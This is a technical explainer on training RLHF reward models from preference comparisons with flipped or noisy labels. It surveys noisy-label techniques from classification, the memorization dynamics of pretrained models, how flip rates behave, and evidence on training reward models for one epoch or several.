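# Using noisy-label techniques from classification to train reward models on flawed comparisons

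## Reward models, wrong labels and four techniques from classification

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, a score that should be higher for responses people prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on people's judgements when nobody can write down a formula for quality. Each judgement is a comparison, or preference pair, made up of two responses to one prompt and a label naming the better one. Some of these labels are wrong. Human annotators get tired or lack the expertise a question needs, and the language models that often replace them also make mistakes. Researchers in image classification had the same problem with mislabelled photographs and developed techniques for training on such data. Four of those techniques are candidates for training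 reward models.

### From a comparison to a loss

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid labelers to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips before a date at the beach. One summary mentions that this is his first ever date, that the pair will cycle there and that he is nervous. Another leaves all that out and describes only a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago. Suppose a labeler picks the first summary, and the reward model, partway through training, gives it a score of 1.2 and the other 0.4. The margin Δ, the score of the response labeled better minus the score of the other, is then 0.8.

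The Bradley–Terry model turns a margin into a probability. It assumes that a judge prefers the first response with probability σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), the logistic function of the score difference, which here gives 0.69. Only the difference counts. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Training then adjusts the network to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average over all pairs of

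loss = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)).

The loss for the beach pair is 0.37. The loss falls towards zero as the margin grows, and for a large negative margin it approximately equals the margin's absolute value.

If the label wrongly names the thinner summary as the better one, the scores are the same but the margin becomes −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The slope of the loss, whose size is 1 − σ(Δ), determines how hard training pushes the scores. That size is 0.31 with the right label and 0.69 with the wrong one. The wrong label therefore pushes the scores more than twice as hard as the right label would, and in the wrong direction. The gap widens as the model gets better at telling the two summaries apart.

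### Why a flipped label matters later on

A finished reward model has two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the responses of a language model (the "policy"), and updates make high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score to stop the policy from drifting into text unlike the reward model's training data. The penalty was β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the policy's starting version.

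Both uses select for high scores, so they also select outputs that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized lightly against an early reward model, labelers liked the summaries better. When they optimized hard, the scores kept rising but labelers liked the summaries less, until scores and labelers' preferences were negatively correlated. This can happen without flipped labels, since a reward model trained on a limited range of summaries will go wrong on unfamiliar ones, but flipped labels add more mistakes that optimization can exploit.

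Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, isolated the effect of the labels by training reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons, with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped at random. The average margin halved at a flip rate of 16% for the small model and 33% for the large one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model orders as labelled, fell by only 0.9 percentage points at a flip rate of 10%. Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The gain from picking shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%. Yet the scores that the reward models gave their picks rose with the number of responses, even when the model had been trained on random labels.

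The margin shrinks partly as a mathematical consequence of the flipped labels. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, the recorded labels favour the better response at most 80% of the time, and the margin that fits them best is at most log 4, or about 1.4. This shrinkage doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, but in reinforcement learning it weakens the score relative to the penalty. The lost best-of-N gains are more worrying because they mean the order got worse. However, Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on the unswapped labels, which also contain errors.

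It is hard to say how many preference labels are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspect labels, on five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. A flagged label may not be wrong, however. A dataset with about half its labels flagged, like SHP, probably contains many near-ties, which are pairs on which careful annotators would split almost evenly, so neither label is an error.

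Wrong labels also harm training that skips the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons with the same pairwise loss. Its implicit score for a response is β times the log of the ratio between the model's current probability for that response and its original probability. In the experiments in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), DPO and its relative SimPO lost accuracy faster than any other method as the share of flipped labels grew.

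### Early learning, then memorization

The techniques from classification rely on the order in which networks learn. A large network can fit a training set perfectly even when the labels are random, so in principle it can learn every labeling error. Arpit and colleagues showed in 2017 that it does not learn them all at once. As *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes the finding, networks first learn simple patterns that hold across many examples, and only later fit the labels that contradict those patterns.

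Liu, Razavian and colleagues gave a well-known demonstration three years later in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020). They randomly flipped 40% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained a ResNet-34, an image network common at the time, for 120 epochs (full passes over the training data) and tracked the wrongly labelled photographs separately. At first the network predicted the true class for many of these photographs, even though it was being trained on the wrong labels. Later it predicted the wrong labels instead. The first phase is called early learning and the second memorization.

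The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives Feldman's stricter definition of memorization, which is the probability that a network predicts an example's label after training on it, minus the probability that it does so after training on the same data without it. For a comparison, this is how much more often the reward model ranks a pair as labelled because that pair was in the training set. If the model would have matched a flipped label without training on that pair, for example because the worse response is longer and the model has learned to favour length, the match counts as a learned bias and not as memorization.

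Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured the two phases in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, using a small network and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy on test images peaked at 96.5% around epoch 5. At that point the network still gave the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled training images. Memorization began around epoch 12 and was half complete by epoch 20. By epoch 200 the network reproduced 98% of the wrong labels, and test accuracy had fallen to 66%. Stopping at epoch 5 would have avoided nearly all of the loss in accuracy, since the same network reached 98.6% when trained on clean labels.

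Liu and colleagues also proved that the two phases occur in a much simpler model, a linear classifier sorting points from two clusters, and their explanation applies to the beach pair too. With two classes, the classifier's loss has the form log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is positive when its prediction matches the label. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with m in place of Δ. At the start, every example pulls on the classifier with about the same force, and the average pull is in the right direction because most labels are right. As the classifier improves, the correctly labelled examples pull less and the wrongly labelled ones pull more, as with the 0.31 and 0.69 above. Eventually the wrongly labelled examples dominate, and the classifier fits them one by one.

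The proof of that last step requires nearly as many dimensions as examples and unlimited training on the same examples. A reward model usually ends in a linear layer that turns a few thousand internal features into the score. If only that layer were trained on the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released, it would have far too few dimensions. Training the whole language model underneath supplies far more capacity, but the proof still requires repeated passes over the data.

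Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports networks that fitted wrong labels sooner, on arithmetic tasks and on MNIST, when every update used the full training set. Reward models train on small batches, so this exception may not apply to them directly, but it shows that what a network learns early depends on how it is trained.

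The evidence from language models, all of it from tasks with a definite right answer, mostly agrees with the image results. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on sums, some of them wrong, first learned to add and later memorized the wrong answers. They still added correctly on new problems, whereas memorizing errors made the MNIST network lose the general rule. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which BERT, a pretrained language model, went through three phases on mislabelled text: fitting, settling and memorization.

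### The four techniques

Small-loss selection trains only on the examples with the lowest current loss. This relies on a high loss being a sign of a wrong label, which is plausible early in training but stops being true once the network has memorized the errors. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) shows that when BERT was trained with 40% wrong labels, the mislabelled examples had higher losses, but the gap narrowed as training went on.

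Co-teaching (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks side by side, each on the low-loss examples the other has chosen. A single network that picks its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. Co-teaching assumes that two networks with different starting weights make different mistakes, so each filters out some of the other's. It also needs an estimate of the flip rate to set how many examples to discard.

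Liu and colleagues' early-learning regularization (ELR) keeps every example and adds a loss term that holds the network's predictions near a running average of its earlier ones. When a wrong label starts to pull a prediction away from that average, the term counteracts it. ELR assumes that the early predictions were right more often than the labels, and that the network trains on each example enough times for the average to be useful.

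Loss correction adjusts the loss so that training on wrong labels still pushes the model toward the right answers. It uses a noise-transition matrix, which gives the probability that each true class is recorded as each observed class. The usual form assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, not on the particular example. Han and colleagues set out to avoid the matrix because it is hard to estimate accurately, especially with many classes. A comparison has only two possible labels, so its matrix is small, but Pan and colleagues argue that the assumption about errors fails for preferences because annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts.

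Techniques from classification might work for reward models because choosing between two responses resembles a two-class problem. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) treats it as one, and in one of its experiments a small image network trains for 100 epochs on 10,000 pairs of MNIST digits, with up to 40% of the labels flipped. Large reward models, by contrast, start from a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* they are usually trained for only one epoch, to avoid overfitting. If a model trains on each pair only once, it has no earlier prediction for that pair that ELR could use, and its loss on the pair, measured before the update, cannot yet reflect any memorization of the label. This leaves open which of the four techniques' assumptions hold for a large pretrained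 model trained on each comparison once.

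## How a comparison label differs from a class label

Unlike a class label such as "cat", which stays the same wherever the photograph sits in a dataset, a comparison label depends on the order of the two responses. If someone swaps them, "the first response is better" must become "the second response is better". This property makes the noise simpler to describe than in classification. Careful annotators also disagree about many comparisons, whereas people rarely dispute which animal a photograph shows, so a wrong comparison label is much harder to recognize.

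### Two error rates become one

Suppose that annotators lean towards whichever response they see first. When the first response is better, they mark the wrong one 5% of the time, and when the second is better, 25% of the time. The noise-transition matrix is then:

| | Label says first | Label says second |
|---|---|---|
| First response is better | 95% | 5% |
| Second response is better | 25% | 75% |

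A reward model's loss depends only on the margin, so swapping the two responses and changing the label to match leaves the loss unchanged. A developer could toss a coin for each pair and make this swap on heads without affecting training. Both rows of the matrix would then contain the same mixture of pairs from the two old rows and have the same error rate. That rate is the average of the two old rates, weighted by how often each response was originally the better one. If the first response was better in half of the pairs, the new rate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%.

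Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, gave this argument in one sentence. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* proves it and gives the general formula. If the first response is better in a share π of the pairs, and the error rates are ε₁ when the first is better and ε₂ when the second is, the single flip rate is

ε = π ε₁ + (1 − π) ε₂.

The swaps do not change the loss, so there is no need to carry them out. However, the proof requires the model's output to change sign when the two responses are swapped. Any difference between two separate scores meets this condition. A model that reads both responses together and outputs a verdict may not, because it can favour a response for its position.

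However, the single rate is an average over pairs, and individual pairs can be far from it. *On Symmetric Losses* gives an example in which the first item is better in 80% of the pairs and their labels are always right, while the labels of the other 20% are wrong half the time, which is no better than chance. The formula gives a flip rate of 10%, but all the errors are in that 20% of pairs, and no amount of swapping spreads them to the rest.

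In the example with the 5% and 25% rates, the 15% average works well if the order of the responses was random, because every pair then had the same chance of landing in either row. But a developer who has a record of the order can do better by using a separate rate for each kind of label. By Bayes' rule, a label in favour of the response shown first is wrong 21% of the time, and a label in favour of the other only 6% of the time. A dataset that stores only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response doesn't record the order, so the developer can't tell which rate applies.

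Randomizing the order of responses does not help when annotators favour something in the text. *On Symmetric Losses* mentions an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's, whatever the quality. When GPT-4's response is listed first, the error rate is 0% if that response is better and 100% if it is worse, although the paper's proof only covers rates below 50%. A reward model can learn to recognize GPT-4's style and score it higher. This bias is consistent, so more data would reinforce it, but an average flip rate would make it look like random error.

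### Flipped labels and honest disagreement

The matrix above takes for granted that one response is better. The Bradley–Terry model allows for doubt. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers response A to response B, and let ε be the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of that annotator's choice. A label in favour of A can then come about in two ways: the annotator chose A and the label is faithful, or the annotator chose B and the label flipped. The probability of observing a label for A is therefore

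p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Subtracting ½ from both sides and collecting terms gives

p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Flips pull every preference towards an even split. At a flip rate of 20%, a preference keeps 60% of its distance from ½, and at 40% it keeps 20%. As long as ε is below ½, the response that most careful annotators prefer also receives most of the labels. Liang and colleagues derived the same formula for DPO, whose ideal solution on flipped data reproduces p̃ instead of p. The error in the probability is 2ε|p − ½|, which is largest for clear pairs and zero for exact ties.

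*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) gives a version with two flip rates, p̃ = (1 − ε₁)p + ε₂(1 − p), for cases where a single rate is not enough. Two rates can reverse a majority, which a single rate below ½ cannot do. Suppose 45% of careful annotators would prefer the response shown first. With the earlier rates of 5% and 25%, that response receives 56.5% of the labels. If annotators see the pair equally often in each order, its share falls to 46.5%, the same as a single flip rate of 15% predicts.

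In most image datasets p is close to 0 or 1, so a label that contradicts a good classifier is probably wrong. That inference is much weaker for comparisons. The table below splits the labels in favour of B, the response that fewer careful annotators prefer, by how they came about. The flip rate is 10% for both pairs.

| | Clear pair (p = 0.95) | Near-tie (p = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| All labels for B | 14.0% | 46.0% |
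| from a flip | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| from an honest vote for B | 4.5% | 40.5% |

About two thirds of the labels for B are flips on the clear pair, compared with about one in eight on the near-tie. If a dataset contained equal numbers of each kind of pair, 30% of its labels would favour the less preferred response, and a quarter of those would be flips. Discarding every label that contradicts a perfect reward model's ranking would therefore remove three honest labels for each flip. The remaining near-ties would all have labels for A, so a model trained on them would learn a large margin where careful annotators are split 55 to 45.

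A single label can't show which kind of pair it came from, and even many labels on one pair only reveal p̃. If 77% of them favour A, the flip rate could be zero and p could be 0.77, giving a true margin of 1.2, or the flip rate could be 20% and p could be 0.95, giving a margin of 2.9. More votes from the same annotators can't distinguish these cases, so outside information is needed, such as an expert's check of some of the labels. The same ambiguity affects training losses, and Liang and colleagues give a theorem on how near-ties make it harder to tell flipped pairs from correct ones by their loss.

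### Label noise in fine-tuned language models

A reward model responds to wrong labels differently from the networks in the best-known experiments on early learning, because it starts from a pretrained language model and they started from random weights.

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT to find the names of people, places and organizations in news text, with up to half of the training labels scrambled. BERT's scores stayed level for several epochs before it began to memorize the errors. With 30% added noise, its validation score on this plateau was only 0.9 points lower than with clean labels. The plateau came from pretraining, since the same architecture started from random weights did not have one. A pretrained image network, however, began memorizing at once. Clustering the examples by training loss identified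 the wrong labels with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 90%.

This robustness also makes rare classes harder to learn. BERT needed about 25 examples of a class before it predicted that class at all. Similarly, a reward model that does not fit isolated errors may also fail to learn correct preferences on unusual prompts.

If pretrained models resist noise this well, special techniques may add little. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) tested four such techniques in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, including co-teaching and two forms of the noise-transition matrix. They favored the techniques by giving co-teaching the true noise rate and one of the matrix methods the true matrix. The baseline was ordinary BERT, with early stopping based on a validation set that also contained wrong labels. On news topics, ordinary BERT lost only about 10 points of accuracy when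 70% of the labels were replaced at random. The best technique never beat it by as much as 4 points, and no technique was best throughout.

Zhu and colleagues also used news in Hausa and Yorùbá labeled by keyword rules, such as one that assigns the topic "Africa" to texts that mention an African country, so the errors depend on the text. In Hausa, where half of the labels were wrong, accuracy fell by up to 35 points, and the noisy-label techniques recovered less than 1.5 points. BERT fitted right and wrong labels at similar rates, so the losses on the two groups overlapped much more than with random errors. A follow-up, *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023), left random noise out of its tests because BERT was already robust to it.

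The 70% figure doesn't carry over to reward models, because a comparison has only two possible labels. The news task had four classes, so at 70% noise the right class still had 30% of the labels and each wrong class had only 23%. With two possible labels, a flip rate of 50% leaves no signal. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* includes a two-class task, judging whether a review is positive. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 94% to 58% for Qwen2 (half a billion parameters) and from 94% to 85% for Llama-2 (7 billion). But Llama-2 scored a point higher with 30% flipped than with none, so these figures probably vary a good deal from run to run.

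Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) report the evidence that is most worrying for reward models in *NoiseBench*. They collected six sets of real labels for the same news sentences from experts, crowd workers, automatic rules, GPT-3.5 and other sources. For each set, they simulated errors that matched its transition matrix, so the same classes were confused about as often. Real errors did more damage than simulated ones in five of the six sets. The experts' labels, with 5.5% noise, lowered the F1 score from 94.0 to 89.8, while a similar amount of simulated noise lowered it to 93.7.

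Merdjanovska and colleagues then trained for 100 epochs and tracked memorization. With simulated errors, the model at first agreed more with the correct labels than with its training labels, the familiar early-learning phase. With real errors, the model fitted the wrong labels from the start, probably because real mistakes follow patterns. For example, crowd workers marked "Swiss" as a place in the name of a Grand Prix, an error that a model can learn as a rule, whereas a simulated error marked "Grand Prix" as a place.

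Early stopping therefore helped little. Even when the researchers picked the best epoch using the clean test set, the average score across all the label sets, including the clean one, rose only from 77.2 to 77.8. The best of six noise-handling methods reached 78.4. Training only on sentences whose labels were all correct gave 86.0, so finding the errors could help a lot, but none of the methods came close to doing so.

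Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones, which leaves the model less capacity for memorizing. In *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) trained BERT on a five-class sentiment task with 60% of the labels wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning peaked at 47.9% accuracy but averaged only 35.5% over the last epochs. LoRA peaked at 48.2% and averaged 46.1% over the last epochs, though it also fitted the correct labels less well.

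In *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, Steele (2026) also found that co-teaching with LoRA did no better than plain training with LoRA. With 30% of the labels wrong, co-teaching scored 91.5% on news topics and 87.7% on film reviews, while plain training scored 91.5% and 88.0%. These were single runs of a small model, but they agree with Zhu and colleagues' findings.

Results on picking out wrong labels by their loss conflict. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) applied small-loss selection to a question-classification task with 40% wrong labels. About 60% of the selected examples were correctly labelled, no better than random selection. The paper's own method, which trains one LoRA module to fit the correct labels and another to fit the wrong ones, reached 99%, though it used GPT-4o to help choose examples to learn from. The gap between the 60% from small-loss selection and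 the 90% reported by Tänzer and colleagues suggests that loss is a usable signal only at the right moment in training, and perhaps only on some tasks.

Early learning does appear in newer models when the errors have no pattern, as with the sums in *Reason to Rote*. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) shows theoretically that when language models are trained by reinforcement learning with some wrong reference answers, correct answers can become more likely early in training, even on the mislabelled problems. The paper's method therefore replaces suspect labels with the model's most common answer.

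None of these experiments used comparisons. The clearest ran for many epochs, while a reward model usually trains for one, although it still sees a response more than once if that response appears in several pairs. Still, preference errors probably resemble the real errors in *NoiseBench* more than they resemble random flips, because annotators who favour long answers, or a language model that favours a certain style, make mistakes in a pattern that a reward model can learn. An experiment that flips preference labels at random is therefore likely to overstate how much early stopping and loss-based selection would help on real data.

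### Flip rates differ from pair to pair

Most techniques assume one flip rate for the whole dataset, but real rates vary because annotators are more likely to confuse two similar responses than two very different ones. *On Symmetric Losses* acknowledges this limitation in its own analysis. Pan and colleagues allow for the variation by giving each example its own error probability. The less reliable an example's label, the more of its expected loss comes from wrong labels.

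Using one flip rate for all pairs can give badly wrong estimates of p. Suppose 90% of careful annotators prefer A on each of two pairs, and the flip rate is 5% for the first pair and 35% for the second. The labels will favour A 86% and 62% of the time. Solving the formula for p with the average flip rate of 20% gives 1.10 for the first pair, which is not a possible probability, and 0.70 for the second, well short of 0.90. Learning a separate rate for each pair would avoid this, but it requires distinguishing a high flip rate from a near-tie, which is impossible from the labels alone.

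## Choosing the number of epochs

Most published reward models are trained for a single epoch. This may not remove the need for noisy-label techniques, even though memorization in the image experiments began only after several epochs. A single epoch can show a model the same response many times, and even one exposure has some lasting effect on the model. Some reward models also improve with a second epoch, and stopping after one forgoes that improvement.

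### Where the single epoch comes from

Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models for one epoch but didn't explain why. OpenAI later gave a reason in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. The paper's 6-billion-parameter reward models tended to overfit after one epoch, meaning they kept improving on the training pairs while getting worse on held-out ones. Meta also chose one epoch for the reward models behind *Llama 2* (2023), because earlier experiments had shown that longer training can lead to overfitting.

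*One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) argued for training language models in a single pass over the data. Training for E epochs is roughly the same as making one pass over a shuffled dataset that contains E copies of every example. If there are no copies, each batch is new to the model, so the loss on that batch shows how well the model handles unseen data. Copies let the model also lower its loss by memorizing examples. The argument suits pretraining, where more text is usually available, but preference labels are expensive, and a developer who stops after one epoch may not get full value from them.

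Some developers now choose the number of epochs according to the fine-tuning method. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) trains reward models with LoRA for two epochs. When its researchers held back 1% of the training data for validation, the validation loss levelled off during the second epoch and did not improve in the third. They used one epoch for full fine-tuning, which they considered more prone to overfitting. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the same numbers of epochs.

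### How one pass can repeat the data

OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. When the researchers first shuffled all these comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass.

This happened because a reward model scores each response separately, so whatever it learns about a response from one pair carries over to every other pair containing that response. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs and can receive eight updates in one epoch. Suppose a labeler ranks four summaries A, B, C and D, from best to worst. Training on the pair A–B raises A's score, and the model may do this partly by learning features peculiar to A's wording, which don't help it score other summaries. When A–C comes up a few hundred batches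 later, its loss is already lower, and by the time A–D comes up, the model has trained on A twice. Extra epochs would have much the same effect.

OpenAI solved this by putting all the comparisons from one ranking into the same batch and averaging their losses. Each ranking then produces one update, which the network computes before it has learned anything from that ranking. According to the InstructGPT paper, this stopped the overfitting and greatly improved both accuracy and loss on validation data. It also took less computation, because the network had to process each response only once. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes another benefit of averaging. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would contribute six times as many loss terms as a prompt with four.

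Grouping probably matters even more when labels are wrong. Suppose the labeler in the example misreads D, the worst summary, and ranks it first. Three of the six comparisons then have flipped labels, and all three push D's score up. If the pairs are shuffled, the network trains on the second and third flipped labels after it has started to score D higher, so it assigns them a higher probability than it assigned the first. Experiments that flip each label independently miss this effect, because in real rankings one misjudged response can flip several labels that reinforce one another.

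### What happens on a second pass

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), which describes the training of a 111-billion-parameter language model, reports that its reward models memorized heavily and that their performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same data. Cohere responded by training in two stages on different data.

In the first stage, Cohere trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples, which an ensemble of reward models had relabelled. The second stage used about 350,000 high-quality samples in batches 64 times smaller. Each sample therefore had far more influence on its update, though the peak learning rate was about 13 times lower. Where the ensemble's label contradicted the human one, Cohere moved the sample to the first stage. This kept the most doubtful labels away from the end of training, when they would have had the most lasting effect.

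Cohere also replaced the usual all-or-nothing labels with probabilities. Its most trusted pairs had a target of 0.999 and its most trusted ties a target of 0.5. For a target t, the loss is lowest when the margin between the two scores is log(t/(1 − t)), which is 6.9 for the trusted pairs and 0 for the ties. With an all-or-nothing label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so each extra epoch can push the scores further apart even after the network has ranked the pair correctly.

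Cohere describes the collapse in one sentence without figures, so it is hard to tell how large the drop was or whether different settings would have prevented it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova give much more detail in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026). They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on two sets of human preferences, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community Alignment (about 137,000 pairs).

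The researchers applied Feldman's definition of memorization, also called counterfactual memorization, to comparisons. It compares models that trained on a pair with models that did not, so they trained 25 models on overlapping subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. Suppose the 20 models that trained on a pair give its label an average probability of 0.90. If the other five give it 0.85, the models learned most of this preference from other pairs, and memorization is only 0.05. If the other five give it 0.40, memorization is 0.50.

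The researchers kept all of a user's pairs together, either in a subset or out of it. Otherwise, a model could have learned a user's tastes from other conversations and applied them to the held-out pair. Because of this grouping, some of the measured memorization may be knowledge of the user rather than of the individual pair. The estimates for single pairs are also noisy because each pair was held out from only five models.

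Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three epochs to observe memorization, although validation results were best after one. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch. The only sudden change at that point is that the model has already trained on the pairs it sees next, so the size of the drop reflects how much it retained about particular pairs. The first drop came after one pass, so a single epoch was enough for the model to retain something, even with LoRA. Five of the runs continued for ten epochs and showed the same pattern.

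Even a single epoch involved some repetition in these experiments. In Community Alignment, users picked the best of four responses, so each choice produced three pairs containing the same chosen response. The researchers had also trained the language model for one epoch to produce the chosen responses before reward training, so none of these responses were new to the model when their labels first appeared in a comparison.

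The memorization reduced accuracy only moderately, from 65% after one epoch to 63% after three on PRISM, and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. LoRA may be one reason these drops were much smaller than the collapse at Cohere, since earlier studies cited by Verhoeven and colleagues found that models memorize less with methods like LoRA than with full fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated part of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, it memorized slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs. They draw no conclusions about models with more than 10 billion parameters.

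### Which pairs the models memorize

In the image experiments, the models mainly fitted the wrong labels late in training. If reward models behaved the same way, memorization should be highest for pairs whose labels contradict what the model has learned from the rest of the data. To find out what caused memorization, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small network to predict it for each pair from features such as the length and tone of the responses and which language model wrote them.

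One of the best predictors was the difference between the ratings a user had given the two responses. It ranked first for Community Alignment and second for PRISM, behind the identity of the models that wrote the responses. The reward models fitted training pairs better when this difference was larger, but a larger difference hardly improved their ranking of pairs they had not trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal reward model would use general rules to predict clear preferences and memorize only difficult cases. They argue that this happens because widening the margin on a pair the model already ranks correctly is a safe way to reduce the loss.

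This finding has a weakness, because the loss for PRISM included a term based on the rating difference, so training treated clear preferences differently. Community Alignment showed the same pattern without such a term, but it has no ratings, so the researchers had to estimate the strength of preferences from the small share of prompts that several users had answered. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) offers some support from a different experiment. When its reward model trained only on the strongest preferences, the loss quickly fell to zero and the model learned surface patterns. Soft labels, which limit the optimal margin, prevented this and improved performance.

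Other results in Verhoeven and colleagues' study look more like the image experiments. The reward models generally favoured long, compliant responses, and they memorized more when a user had preferred the shorter response or a refusal. In the most memorized part of PRISM, the chosen response was typically brief and sometimes a single word. A flipped label often creates this kind of pair because it contradicts a rule that works for most of the data, but a user who sincerely wanted a short answer creates one too. Neither dataset records which labels are errors, so the study can't show how much of the memorization was of wrong labels.

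The evidence on how quickly large reward models memorize flipped labels is indirect. A direct test would flip a known set of training labels and count, after each epoch and for several model sizes, how many of those pairs the model ranks according to the flipped label. The closest experiments on reward models did not do this. Wu found that the smaller of two models still ordered more than 61% of test pairs correctly with 30% of the training labels swapped, but accuracy on test pairs does not show how many of the swapped labels the model had memorized. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (covered below) observed overfitting at three model sizes but did not track individual labels.

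*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows that training for several epochs on very noisy data need not be disastrous. It trained for five epochs on labels that also record how much better the preferred response is. When half of the labels were arbitrary, accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better response, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. If the arbitrary labels favoured each response equally often, about half of them were correct by chance, so the flip rate was about 25%. The drop of nearly nine points includes the harm that the same noise would have done in a single epoch. Accuracy fell less on safety questions than on most others, perhaps because the preferences there are clearer.

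### When a second epoch helps

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested the convention directly. They trained reward models for one, two and three epochs and scored them on a harder benchmark, in which the model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. Random guessing would get 25% on these questions. The base models were Tulu 3 8B SFT and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, two open language models. The training data was either Tulu, with 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, or Skywork, with 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The average scores were:

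| Base model | Training data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

In four of the five rows, two epochs beat one. Three epochs did not beat two in any row. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, since two of the team's models with identical settings scored 60.0 and 59.1. The gains of about three points in the first two rows are more convincing.

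The learning rate made the biggest difference. At the highest rate, each extra epoch lowered the score by about three points, but at the two lower rates, a second epoch helped the same model on the same data. One pass at a low rate apparently leaves the model undertrained. The number of epochs is therefore hard to interpret without the learning rate, which also affects how far the weights move and how much the network can memorize. A high learning rate might explain part of the collapse at Cohere, where the first stage's peak rate was twice the highest in the table, although its batches of 1,024 would have allowed for a higher rate.

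The benchmark's closest equivalent to near-ties is its set of questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and gives the correct answers similar scores. At the highest learning rate, the score on these questions fell from 40.3 after one epoch to 31.1 after three. At the middle rate it rose from 51.7 to 58.2, although the overall score peaked at two epochs.

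Malik and colleagues also used some of the reward models to select responses or to train policies with reinforcement learning. At the highest learning rate, picking the best of 16 responses gave an average score of 51.5 with the reward model trained for one epoch and 48.0 with the one trained for three. Reinforcement learning with the same two models gave almost identical scores, 60.7 and 60.2. However, it barely distinguished between decent reward models that shared a base model and training prompts with the policy, since most of them led to scores of around 60. Eight of the team's 18 best reward models had trained for two epochs, and the paper cites four earlier projects that got good results with two or more.

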